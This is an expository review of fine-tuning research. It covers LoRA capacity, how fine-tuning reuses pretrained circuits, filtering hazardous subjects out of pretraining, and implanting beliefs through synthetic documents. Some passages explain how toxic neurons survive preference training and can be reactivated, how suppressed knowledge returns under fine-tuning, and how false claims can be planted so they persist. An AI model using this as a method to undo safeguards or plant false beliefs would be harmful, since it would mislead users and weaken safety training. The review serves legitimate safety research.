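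These theorems require all the matrices involved to be invertible, and they assume that LoRA can adjust the constants each layer adds as well as the matrices. The transformer theorem also leaves out skip connections, the paths in real transformers that carry a layer's input around that layer. Most importantly, the theorems prove only that a suitable LoRA exists, and training might not find it.

The product example shows how this can happen. Suppose training starts with c at zero and every output weight at zero, which are the best output weights for that value of c. None of the features correlates with the product, so over the four inputs the loss has no slope with respect to any output weight. It has no slope with respect to c either, because h has an output weight of zero, so changing h doesn't affect the output. Training on all four inputs together would never leave this point, even though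 an exact solution is nearby. In real training, random variation between batches usually moves the weights past such points, but not always quickly.

The data also matter. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that Zeng and Lee's result concerns capacity, not the number of examples a model needs. In a spatial reasoning example from *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), the content of the data mattered more than the rank. When the rank of a LoRA was cut from 16 to 1, it still solved all 128 problems in one set and 196 to 199 out of 200 in another. Training it on only the final answers, without the worked solutions, lowered its accuracy, with the rest of the set-up unchanged. Since the LoRA could express the behaviour in both cases, the drop came from the change in data, not a lack of capacity.

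### Training a handful of numbers

Researchers have also measured how small an update can be and still work. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of trained numbers. However long training lasts, the weights can move in only as many independent directions as z has entries. The researchers called the smallest length of z that recovered 90% of full fine-tuning's performance the intrinsic dimension of the task. For a RoBERTa model that had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, about 200 numbers were enough. (That is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "yes" every time is right about two thirds of the time on that test.) They also found that intrinsic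 dimension fell as pretraining went on, and that larger models tended to have lower values.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a few numbers that control fixed random changes to the model's matrices, and it can share them across every layer. They used RL to train 13 such numbers for an already post-trained Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion weights. The model then solved 91% of the GSM8K problems.

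How much of that score came from the training is unclear, because the paper gives two starting scores for this model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. With the higher one, the model gained only about three points. The average over six maths tests, most of them harder, is better evidence:

| Numbers trained with RL | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
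| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training just thirteen numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight, and training 196 produced 87% of it. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold only 208 bits, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already, as with the short programs in the work on task complexity. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

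On GSM8K, Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether a tiny update could make a model honest.

The size of the update needed also depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning (RL) did to reach the same performance. With 120 trained parameters, RL reached 95% on GSM8K and SFT reached 84%.

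### When does LoRA fall behind?

These tiny updates are hard to reconcile with the findings of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with responses or about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports in its summary of the Llama-2-7B results that LoRAs of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on both kinds of data, and that rank 256 closed the gap only for the prompts and responses. The changes from full fine-tuning also had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA.

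Thinking Machines found a much smaller difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and testing a range of learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) for each rank. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA's loss matched that of full fine-tuning when the rank was high enough. In RL on maths problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

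Much of the disagreement disappears once we count how much information the data contain. In SFT, a model gets something to learn from every token, and Thinking Machines estimates about one bit per token as the cost of memorising a typical dataset. The common RL methods give the model one reward at the end of each attempt, which carries about one bit however long the attempt was. Other researchers have found that networks can store about two bits per weight after long training. Applied to a model of 8 billion weights, with 500 tokens assumed for each prompt and response, these figures give rough estimates:

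| Training | Bits in the data | LoRA rank | Bits the LoRA can store |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on 10,000 maths problems, 32 attempts each | 320,000 | 1 | 6 million |
| SFT on 100,000 prompts and responses | 50 million | 64 | 350 million |
| Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens | 20 billion | 256 | 1.4 billion |

The estimates explain why rank 1 is enough for RL and why even rank 256 falls short on 20 billion tokens. They don't explain why rank 64 did worse on the prompts and responses, where it should have had more than enough capacity. The learning rate may be part of the reason, since LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning. The choice of layers also matters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA with about the same number of parameters on the other large matrices, which hold most of the weights. Zeng and Lee's transformer theorem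 relies mainly on attention matrices, which is another reason not to use it as a guide to training.

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) estimates the minimum rank a LoRA needs for a given model and task. In tests on three language classification tasks with a model of 1.5 billion weights, LoRAs below the estimated rank finished with a worse loss, while those at or above it finished very close to full fine-tuning. One alignment result is also encouraging. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a rank-128 LoRA trained to make a model resist attacks on its safeguards came within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning.

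A behaviour that takes a large update to train may still be built from what the model learned in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs a larger update than RL because the model has to fit every detail of the examples, including wording irrelevant to the task. In RL, the reward separates the details that matter from the rest. An SFT run on 5,000 corrections of false premises might need a large LoRA mainly to imitate the style of whoever wrote them.

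A model learns nothing from RL if all its attempts fail, because they all get the same reward. So RL can succeed with very little information partly because some of the model's attempts already succeed.

### Full fine-tuning can distort useful features

Training every weight gives a model the most freedom to change, but it can also do more damage. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning of pretrained image models with training only a new final layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in the training set, but about 7 points less accurate on images that differed from them, such as sketches instead of photographs.

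Kumar and colleagues traced the problem to the new final layer, which starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors cause the earlier layers to change to compensate. This alters the features of images similar to the training data but leaves those of other images mostly unchanged. The final layer then fits the altered features and does badly on the rest. When they trained the final layer first and then the whole model, accuracy on the unfamiliar images was about 10 points higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning.

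Developers of assistants normally keep the pretrained output layer, so this cause should matter less for them. Malladi and colleagues' results fit that expectation. When they gave RoBERTa a new output layer, the kernel scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with the original layer. The pretrained features seem to explain less of what fine-tuning does when it starts with a new output layer.

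Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour fail in new situations by distorting pretrained features that would have supported it. Suppose a fully fine-tuned assistant corrects false premises in English but not in Portuguese. The base model may never have had a concept that covered both languages, or training on English examples may have changed its English features without changing the Portuguese ones to match. An engineer could train only the final layer on the same English examples and test that version in Portuguese. If it did better, the base model's features must have been good enough for the task in both languages, and full fine-tuning must have made them less useful.

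## What happens inside a model when it is fine-tuned?

A fine-tuned model that corrects false premises may be using a feature it learned in pretraining or one that fine-tuning created, and its answers could look the same either way. Researchers have therefore compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning, mostly with four methods.

- Probing trains a simple classifier to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a comment is insulting. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it.
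- Pruning removes weights or neurons (the units in a layer that each produce one number) and checks which behaviours disappear or come back.
- Circuit tracing copies the activations of one component from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the answer changes. Doing this for many components gives a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.
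- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features, most of which a person can name.

### A wrapper around an old skill

The most controlled comparison comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained small transformers on tasks such as counting the a's in artificial strings of letters, then fine-tuned them to count b's. They varied the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about b, from 0.1% to 30%. They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data, where every string had one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

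When the model had rarely been trained to count b's in pretraining and every fine-tuning string had one more b than a, it learned the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. It did well on new strings only if they also had one more b than a, and it became much worse at counting a's. Yet removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's, at least when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. A probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. If the pretrained model computes C(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)), where g adds one in this case.

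They then trained the models to count a again. Models that had seen b fairly often in pretraining recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen b took about 3,000. A comparison model, which had learned to count b in pretraining instead of a, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The old skill therefore clearly survived in the models that had seen b fairly often, but in those that had rarely seen it, the skill reduced the training needed by only about a third.

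Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could do more than add a wrapper. Even when only 0.1% of the pretraining questions had been about b, a model could learn to count b properly, but only with the higher learning rate and fine-tuning data in which the shortcut sometimes failed. Little exposure in pretraining, ambiguous data and small updates had all contributed to the earlier failure. An engineer who saw only the failed run might have concluded that the model could not learn the skill.

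A further experiment used small models pretrained on children's stories. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned a model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had one. Training it for 30 steps on stories with twists raised this to 56%. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps, so the first model had evidently kept the skill that fine-tuning was meant to remove. After 3,000 steps, the model that had seen no twists in pretraining was writing them in 81% of its stories, so fine-tuning still worked without the relevant pretraining but took longer.

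### Training a model to avoid toxic text

If fine-tuning tends to leave old skills in place, safety training may leave unwanted ones in place too. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this in GPT-2 medium, an early and small OpenAI model. They concentrated on its layers of neurons, which alternate with the attention layers. Such a layer takes in a list of activations x and outputs

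Σ σ(k_i·x) v_i,

where the sum runs over its 4,096 neurons. The list k_i determines what neuron i responds to, and v_i is what the neuron adds to the activations. The function σ keeps the neuron's contribution close to zero when k_i·x is negative.

The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to find a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 128 neurons whose v_i were most closely aligned with that direction. Several of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, to make the model favour harmless continuations over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

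The weights had barely changed, and the k_i and v_i of the toxic neurons were almost exactly as before. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted x so that k_i·x was lower for the toxic neurons, so they added less of v_i. When the researchers multiplied the k_i of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. The model could still write toxic text, and training had only made it less likely to do so.

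There is good evidence that these neurons survived, but bypassing them explains little of the reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on four models. Then, in each pretrained model, they changed the activations of only the 256 most toxic neurons to match the trained version. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full reduction. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the others moved them towards it.

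Yang and colleagues also tried reducing toxicity without training, by adjusting the activations of neurons in the pretrained model according to how each neuron's v_i lined up with the toxicity direction. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Pretrained | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Activations adjusted, no training |
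|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

Adjusting the activations worked at least as well as DPO on every model, though it worsened one measure of text quality. Since the toxicity direction came from the pretrained models, they must already have had what they needed to avoid toxic wording. But this is a fairly easy form of restraint, and a model can avoid toxic wording while still giving harmful advice, as LIMA could have done when it recommended a drug for the neighbour's dog.

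### Existing circuits get stronger

Studies of circuits can show whether fine-tuning changes how a model computes an answer, as well as which words it is likely to produce. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, where random guessing would get 14%. Two copies fine-tuned only on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, were right 82% of the time.

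The researchers traced the base model's answers to 72 attention heads. Some of these heads find the right object's position in the text, others pass that position along, and a last group copies the object from that position. The 72 heads still gave 66% accuracy when the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. The same heads gave 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, nearly nine tenths of those models' full accuracy.

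When Prakash and colleagues traced the circuits from scratch in models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found 175 heads in each. These included nearly all of the 72 heads in the base model's circuit, and the additional heads did the same jobs. Copying the outputs of the last group of heads from a fine-tuned model into the base model was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. It seems that arithmetic training improved a method for tracking objects that the base model already had.

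Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* after training GPT-2 small directly on the task they were studying, which was to finish sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". They measured how much higher the model scored the right name (Rebecca) than the repeated one (Mark). The gap grew from 6.3 after one pass through the training data to 26.8 after 100.

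Even after 100 passes through the training data, researchers found no new mechanism in the model. The attention heads that copied the right name did so more strongly, and other heads began copying it too. Some backup heads, which normally copy names only when researchers disable the main heads, began doing so all the time. Training also strengthened the heads that lower the score of the right name, which suggests that it amplified the existing circuit as a whole instead of producing a better one.

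Chhabra and colleagues then trained the model on wrong names to see which parts of it would be damaged. The damage was mostly in the attention heads of the original circuit, and a few passes through correct data restored them.

### New circuits for tasks the model does badly

GPT-2 already gets about 98% of these sentences right without fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tasks make fine-tuning seem to change a model less than it does, because there is little left to learn. So they chose five kinds of arithmetic that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, did badly.

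| Task | Pretrained | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction within 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components affected the model's answer, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They repeated this at intervals during training. On the three tasks compared in the main text, connections changed two to three times as much as components, relative to their initial numbers in the circuit. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by rewiring components that were already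 in use.

They also tested whether the rewired layers mattered by giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most than to the rest. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences it was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. The map of changed connections could therefore be used to improve training, which is better evidence that those layers matter than the map alone.

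The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. In their study, arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task by 16 percentage points, whereas Wang and colleagues trained models on the tasks themselves and raised accuracy by more than 55 points on each. A larger gain may require changing more connections. Some of the difference between components and connections is also expected, because a component can stay in a circuit while several of its connections change.

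New connections don't require new features. For example, fine-tuning could connect a component that detects even numbers to one that halves numbers. The circuit would be new, but both components would come from pretraining. Pythia's scores of 16% to 40% before fine-tuning suggest that it already had at least some of the parts needed for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also studied two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They merged the circuits for the two separate steps, and 69 of the 100 most important connections in the merged circuit were also among the top 100 for the combined task. Pairs of circuits for different single tasks shared only 42 to 51 of their top 100 connections.

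Work on reasoning models supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that training a model to reason puts the base model's representations to new uses. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) puts more emphasis on what changes. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, it finds that reasoning training reorganises how activations develop over the course of a solution, and that the model moves between internal states in clearer patterns. But when the researchers transplanted these dynamics into base models, the base models did better on hard problems, which suggests they already had the skills for the individual steps.

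### Looking for new features

A circuit study can show that two components have a new connection without showing what passes between them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with this. In the standard form, the autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list c and then tries to rebuild x:

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and M and b are trained. The training loss is

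|x − x̂|² + α Σ|c_i|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. Each row of M is then the direction of one feature, and the rows together form a dictionary.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used autoencoders to compare a model with about one billion weights, Gemma 3 1B, before and after training on four separate tasks: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The comparison used cosine similarity,

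cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|),

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The raw activations before and after training had a similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested. But when Chopra passed them through the autoencoder, the similarity between the resulting lists of features fell as low as 0.557. The lowest value came from a late layer after training on logical inference. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

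The drop is real, but it probably exaggerates the change. A similarity of 0.96 still leaves a sizeable difference, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 28% of their length. The autoencoders Chopra used also set a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and fine-tuning moves a feature from 1.05 to 0.95, its value becomes 0. Many such small shifts could lower the similarity a great deal.

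Chopra also reports that safety training is unusual in changing early layers most, with 30 features switching on or off in an early layer and 10 in a late one. These counts don't show that safety training switched three times as many features in the early layer, because the method looked up ten switched features for each direction of change it flagged as unusual. It flagged three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer, so the counts had to be 30 and 10.

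The choice of model matters even more, because this version of Gemma had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment began. The experiment can therefore show how further training changes an assistant, but not how a base model becomes one.

Chopra also kept the autoencoder's dictionary fixed, so it had no entry for any feature that fine-tuning created. If fine-tuning created a direction for "the user is mistaken", the autoencoder would have to represent it as a mixture of old features or leave it out of the reconstructed activations. Chopra found that training on logical inference switched several features related to computer code, though the task had no code in it. This may be a side effect of training, or the autoencoder may have used the code features to represent something new.

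A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature i has a single strength c_i for a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

x_base ≈ Σ c_i d_i^base,  x_tuned ≈ Σ c_i d_i^tuned.

If d_i^base is close to zero and d_i^tuned is not, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that feature i exists only in the fine-tuned model. The penalty on long lists can favour ignoring a feature that is weak in the base model over representing it, so a feature that looks new may be an old one that fine-tuning strengthened. To check, researchers can look for feature i's direction in the base model's activations and test whether adding it there changes the base model's behaviour.

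### What can a failure to find new features show?

When researchers find only mechanisms that existed before fine-tuning in a fine-tuned model, the most likely explanation is often that the task needed nothing else. Prakash and colleagues began with a model that could already track objects, and Chhabra and colleagues with one that could already pick the right name. Jain and colleagues say that a pretrained model is unlikely to lack any capability relevant to its fine-tuning task, and they designed their main experiments around that assumption. These studies are good evidence that fine-tuning reuses suitable mechanisms when they are available, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when they aren't.

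The methods can also miss new features that fine-tuning builds. Prakash and colleagues traced only attention heads and treated all the layers of neurons as part of the circuit. If fine-tuning had built a new feature in one of those layers, the set of heads might have looked the same. They also tested whether heads carried information about the object, the box's label or the position. One of the four groups of heads showed no effect in any of these tests, so they had to infer its function from where it attended.

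Small changes to the weights don't rule out new features either, as the earlier example of multiplying two inputs showed. The tiny weight changes that Lee and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence than their finding that the toxic neurons remained and still worked.

A failure to find new features would be more convincing if researchers looked where they had good reason to expect them. The story model that had seen no twists in pretraining is a promising case, since it learned to write them in about 3,000 steps of fine-tuning. Researchers could train a crosscoder on that model before and after fine-tuning, and on a model that had seen twists all along. If a feature for twists appeared only after fine-tuning, the training had probably built it. If the model instead relied on older features, such as one for a character who believes something false, then it had already learned most of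 what it needed to write twists from stories without them.

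## What happens when the needed facts were never learned in pretraining?

Jain and colleagues could be sure that plot twists were new to one of their story models because they had chosen its pretraining stories. Researchers can more easily ensure that a fact is new to a model than that a skill or concept is, because they can remove a fact from the training text or invent one that appears nowhere else.

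### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each one a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. They put these details into six-sentence biographies and pretrained small language models only on these biographies, which covered all 100,000 people. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

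When each person had only one biography, the models learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. With full fine-tuning, they could also answer nearly every question in the fine-tuning set. But they got only 9.7% of the questions about the other people right. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a larger model, more than a thousand passes through the biographies, and LoRAs of many ranks, and none of these solved the problem. More variety in the biographies did:

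| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in the usual order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the usual order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained probes to read each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the models that had seen one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer almost perfectly at the word just before the employer's name, but only 2% of the time at earlier points. These models had learned to produce the employer from the preceding sentences instead of connecting it with the person, as if anyone born on a certain day who had studied communications at MIT must work for Meta. A question contains only the person's name, so it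 lacked the other details the models needed to produce the answer.

When each biography appeared in five wordings with its details in random order, a probe could read nearly all six details before the biography had mentioned any of them. No detail reliably came before another, so the name was the only dependable clue. The date of birth, the exception among the single biographies, supports this explanation. It always came straight after the name, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

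The model could recite the employer, so the fact was clearly in its weights, but fine-tuning on questions about other people didn't make it available. A model may therefore be unable to use a fact that was in its pretraining text, even after fine-tuning, so this kind of failure doesn't show that the fact was missing.

Two other changes to pretraining helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for questions about those who had just one. The models seem to have learned a better way of storing facts in general.

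Real pretraining text is closer to these versions than to the single biographies, because the web describes well-known people and events in many ways and contains many questions with answers. An almost complete failure is therefore unlikely for famous facts, but more plausible for something that appeared in a single document, such as a warning on one manufacturer's website.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

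In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out documents about areas of biology that could help someone cause harm. Their simplest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the stricter of two tests about the missing subject.

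The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. They report that the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Models that learn such a subject in pretraining and have it suppressed afterwards usually recover it within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly brought back the facts in the suppressed models, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject. The articles didn't contain the facts, so the suppressed models must have already had them. Training on unrelated text is therefore a useful test of whether a model lacks a fact. If the fact comes back, the model had only stopped using it.

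Next, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the missing subject, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. They could evidently read a technical passage, follow its vocabulary well enough and pick out the answer, so what they lacked was the facts and not the skill of using them. (The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary at hand, so good scores don't show that the models could reason like a biologist.)

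The 305 million tokens used in fine-tuning come to less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. If the filtered documents were of average length, the filter removed roughly 40 billion tokens, though much of that text had little to do with the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Their experiment shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning did not replace the missing pretraining, but it doesn't show how much would be enough.

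O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that the result extends from facts to a model's tendencies, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant. If they are right, a model's resistance to relearning a body of science is weak evidence of how hard it would be to train a tendency into a model that had seen few examples of it.

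### How much text does it take to relearn medicine?

Two other groups measured more directly how hard relearning is, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They replaced individual medical words and phrases with a blank marker instead of dropping whole documents, so they could filter a paragraph about infections in an article on farming and keep the rest of the article.

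An unfiltered model would need only an estimated 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with this filtering. If whole documents were removed instead, it would need about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

The figure of 7,000 shows how little medicine the model had learned. To measure how much training it would take to teach the filtered models medicine, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. The model whose pretraining data had individual words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a form of training meant to erase a subject. The model whose data had whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

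In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give the absolute amounts for a model with about one billion weights. They also went further than leaving medicine out, by adjusting the weights once every 50 steps of pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each version had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

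| Version of the model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 0.10 million |
| Medical documents removed, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Medical words and phrases removed | 0.23 million |
| Medical documents removed, with active suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The first version needed about a hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Even the version with active suppression caught up after fine-tuning on 0.01% as much text as it saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the first version needed, so the two results look hard to reconcile.

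Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next token of a medical paper. A model can improve its predictions a great deal by learning the layout and vocabulary of such papers, without learning which drug treats which disease. The two measures gave different results even within Glarou and Jaggi's own study. Long after the suppressed model had caught up at predicting medical papers, it still did worse on medical questions than the model that had only had documents removed. Their unfiltered model was also small and briefly trained, so it had probably learned little medicine and was easy to match.

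Fine-tuning on a novel's worth of text may be enough to make a model sound familiar with a subject. But a fluent answer about drug interactions after such training would be poor evidence that the model has learned them.

A model can also learn how to respond to questions about facts it lacks. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose pretraining data had medical words removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. But the model whose data had medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

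Rathi and Radford think the first model succeeded because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Probes on the filtered models were worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, which fits this explanation. A model that knows no medicine can learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would probably struggle to refuse only the dangerous ones. The pharmacy assistant has to make that kind of distinction, because it should warn about only some pairs of medicines.

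### Early experiments with new facts

Several well-known experiments from 2023 and 2024 made fine-tuning look like a poor way to teach a model facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions about facts it didn't know. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions. One interpretation is that such training teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

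Berglund and colleagues (2023) also found, in *The Reversal Curse*, that models fine-tuned on sentences like "A is B" usually failed to learn that B is A. For example, a model might learn that an invented person composed a piece of music, yet be unable to name the composer when asked about the piece. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that the model may store the fact with the composer's name, so a question that mentions only the piece doesn't retrieve it.

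Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts, but they could answer where the person's spouse was born only if they first wrote down the spouse's name. The pharmacy assistant could fail in the same way with the branded painkiller.

These experiments used older models and mostly taught each fact through short statements or question-answer pairs. Newer work has used far more text for each fact, with much better results.

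### Teaching facts with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe false claims. They chose 24, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and had another language model turn this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 LoRA on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that had already been post-trained.

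The model then used the false claims in tasks that were very different from the documents. When asked to write software for a smart oven, the cake model used the wrong temperature. The claims also affected its estimates of quantities several steps removed, such as a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. The model wrote long answers in these tasks, so the results don't contradict Balesni and colleagues' findings about immediate answers.

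Models trained on documents also kept most of the beliefs when challenged. The researchers told the model that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue with it over several turns. Models that had received the claim only in a prompt often gave it up.

The false beliefs typically began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it helped a great deal on tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant. A developer who tests only with direct questions could therefore think that a narrow set of documents had worked as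 well as a varied one.

The size of the update mattered less than the amount of training. A rank-1 LoRA did much worse than a rank-64 one after one pass through the documents, but it implanted the beliefs strongly after ten passes. An engineer who stopped after the first pass could easily have concluded that the LoRA was too small.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success with synthetic documents. They tried to strengthen their filtered models' ignorance by training them on false versions of the removed texts, but this often raised the models' scores on the removed subject. They suspect the documents helped the models guess answers to multiple-choice questions. They also had each text rewritten separately, so the false claims probably weren't consistent with one another. Slocum and colleagues started from a single description for each claim, and found that consistency with that description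 mattered much more than how realistic the documents looked.

### False claims that contradict what the model knows

The documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used the false law in physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a passage containing the same law, it could identify the law as false.

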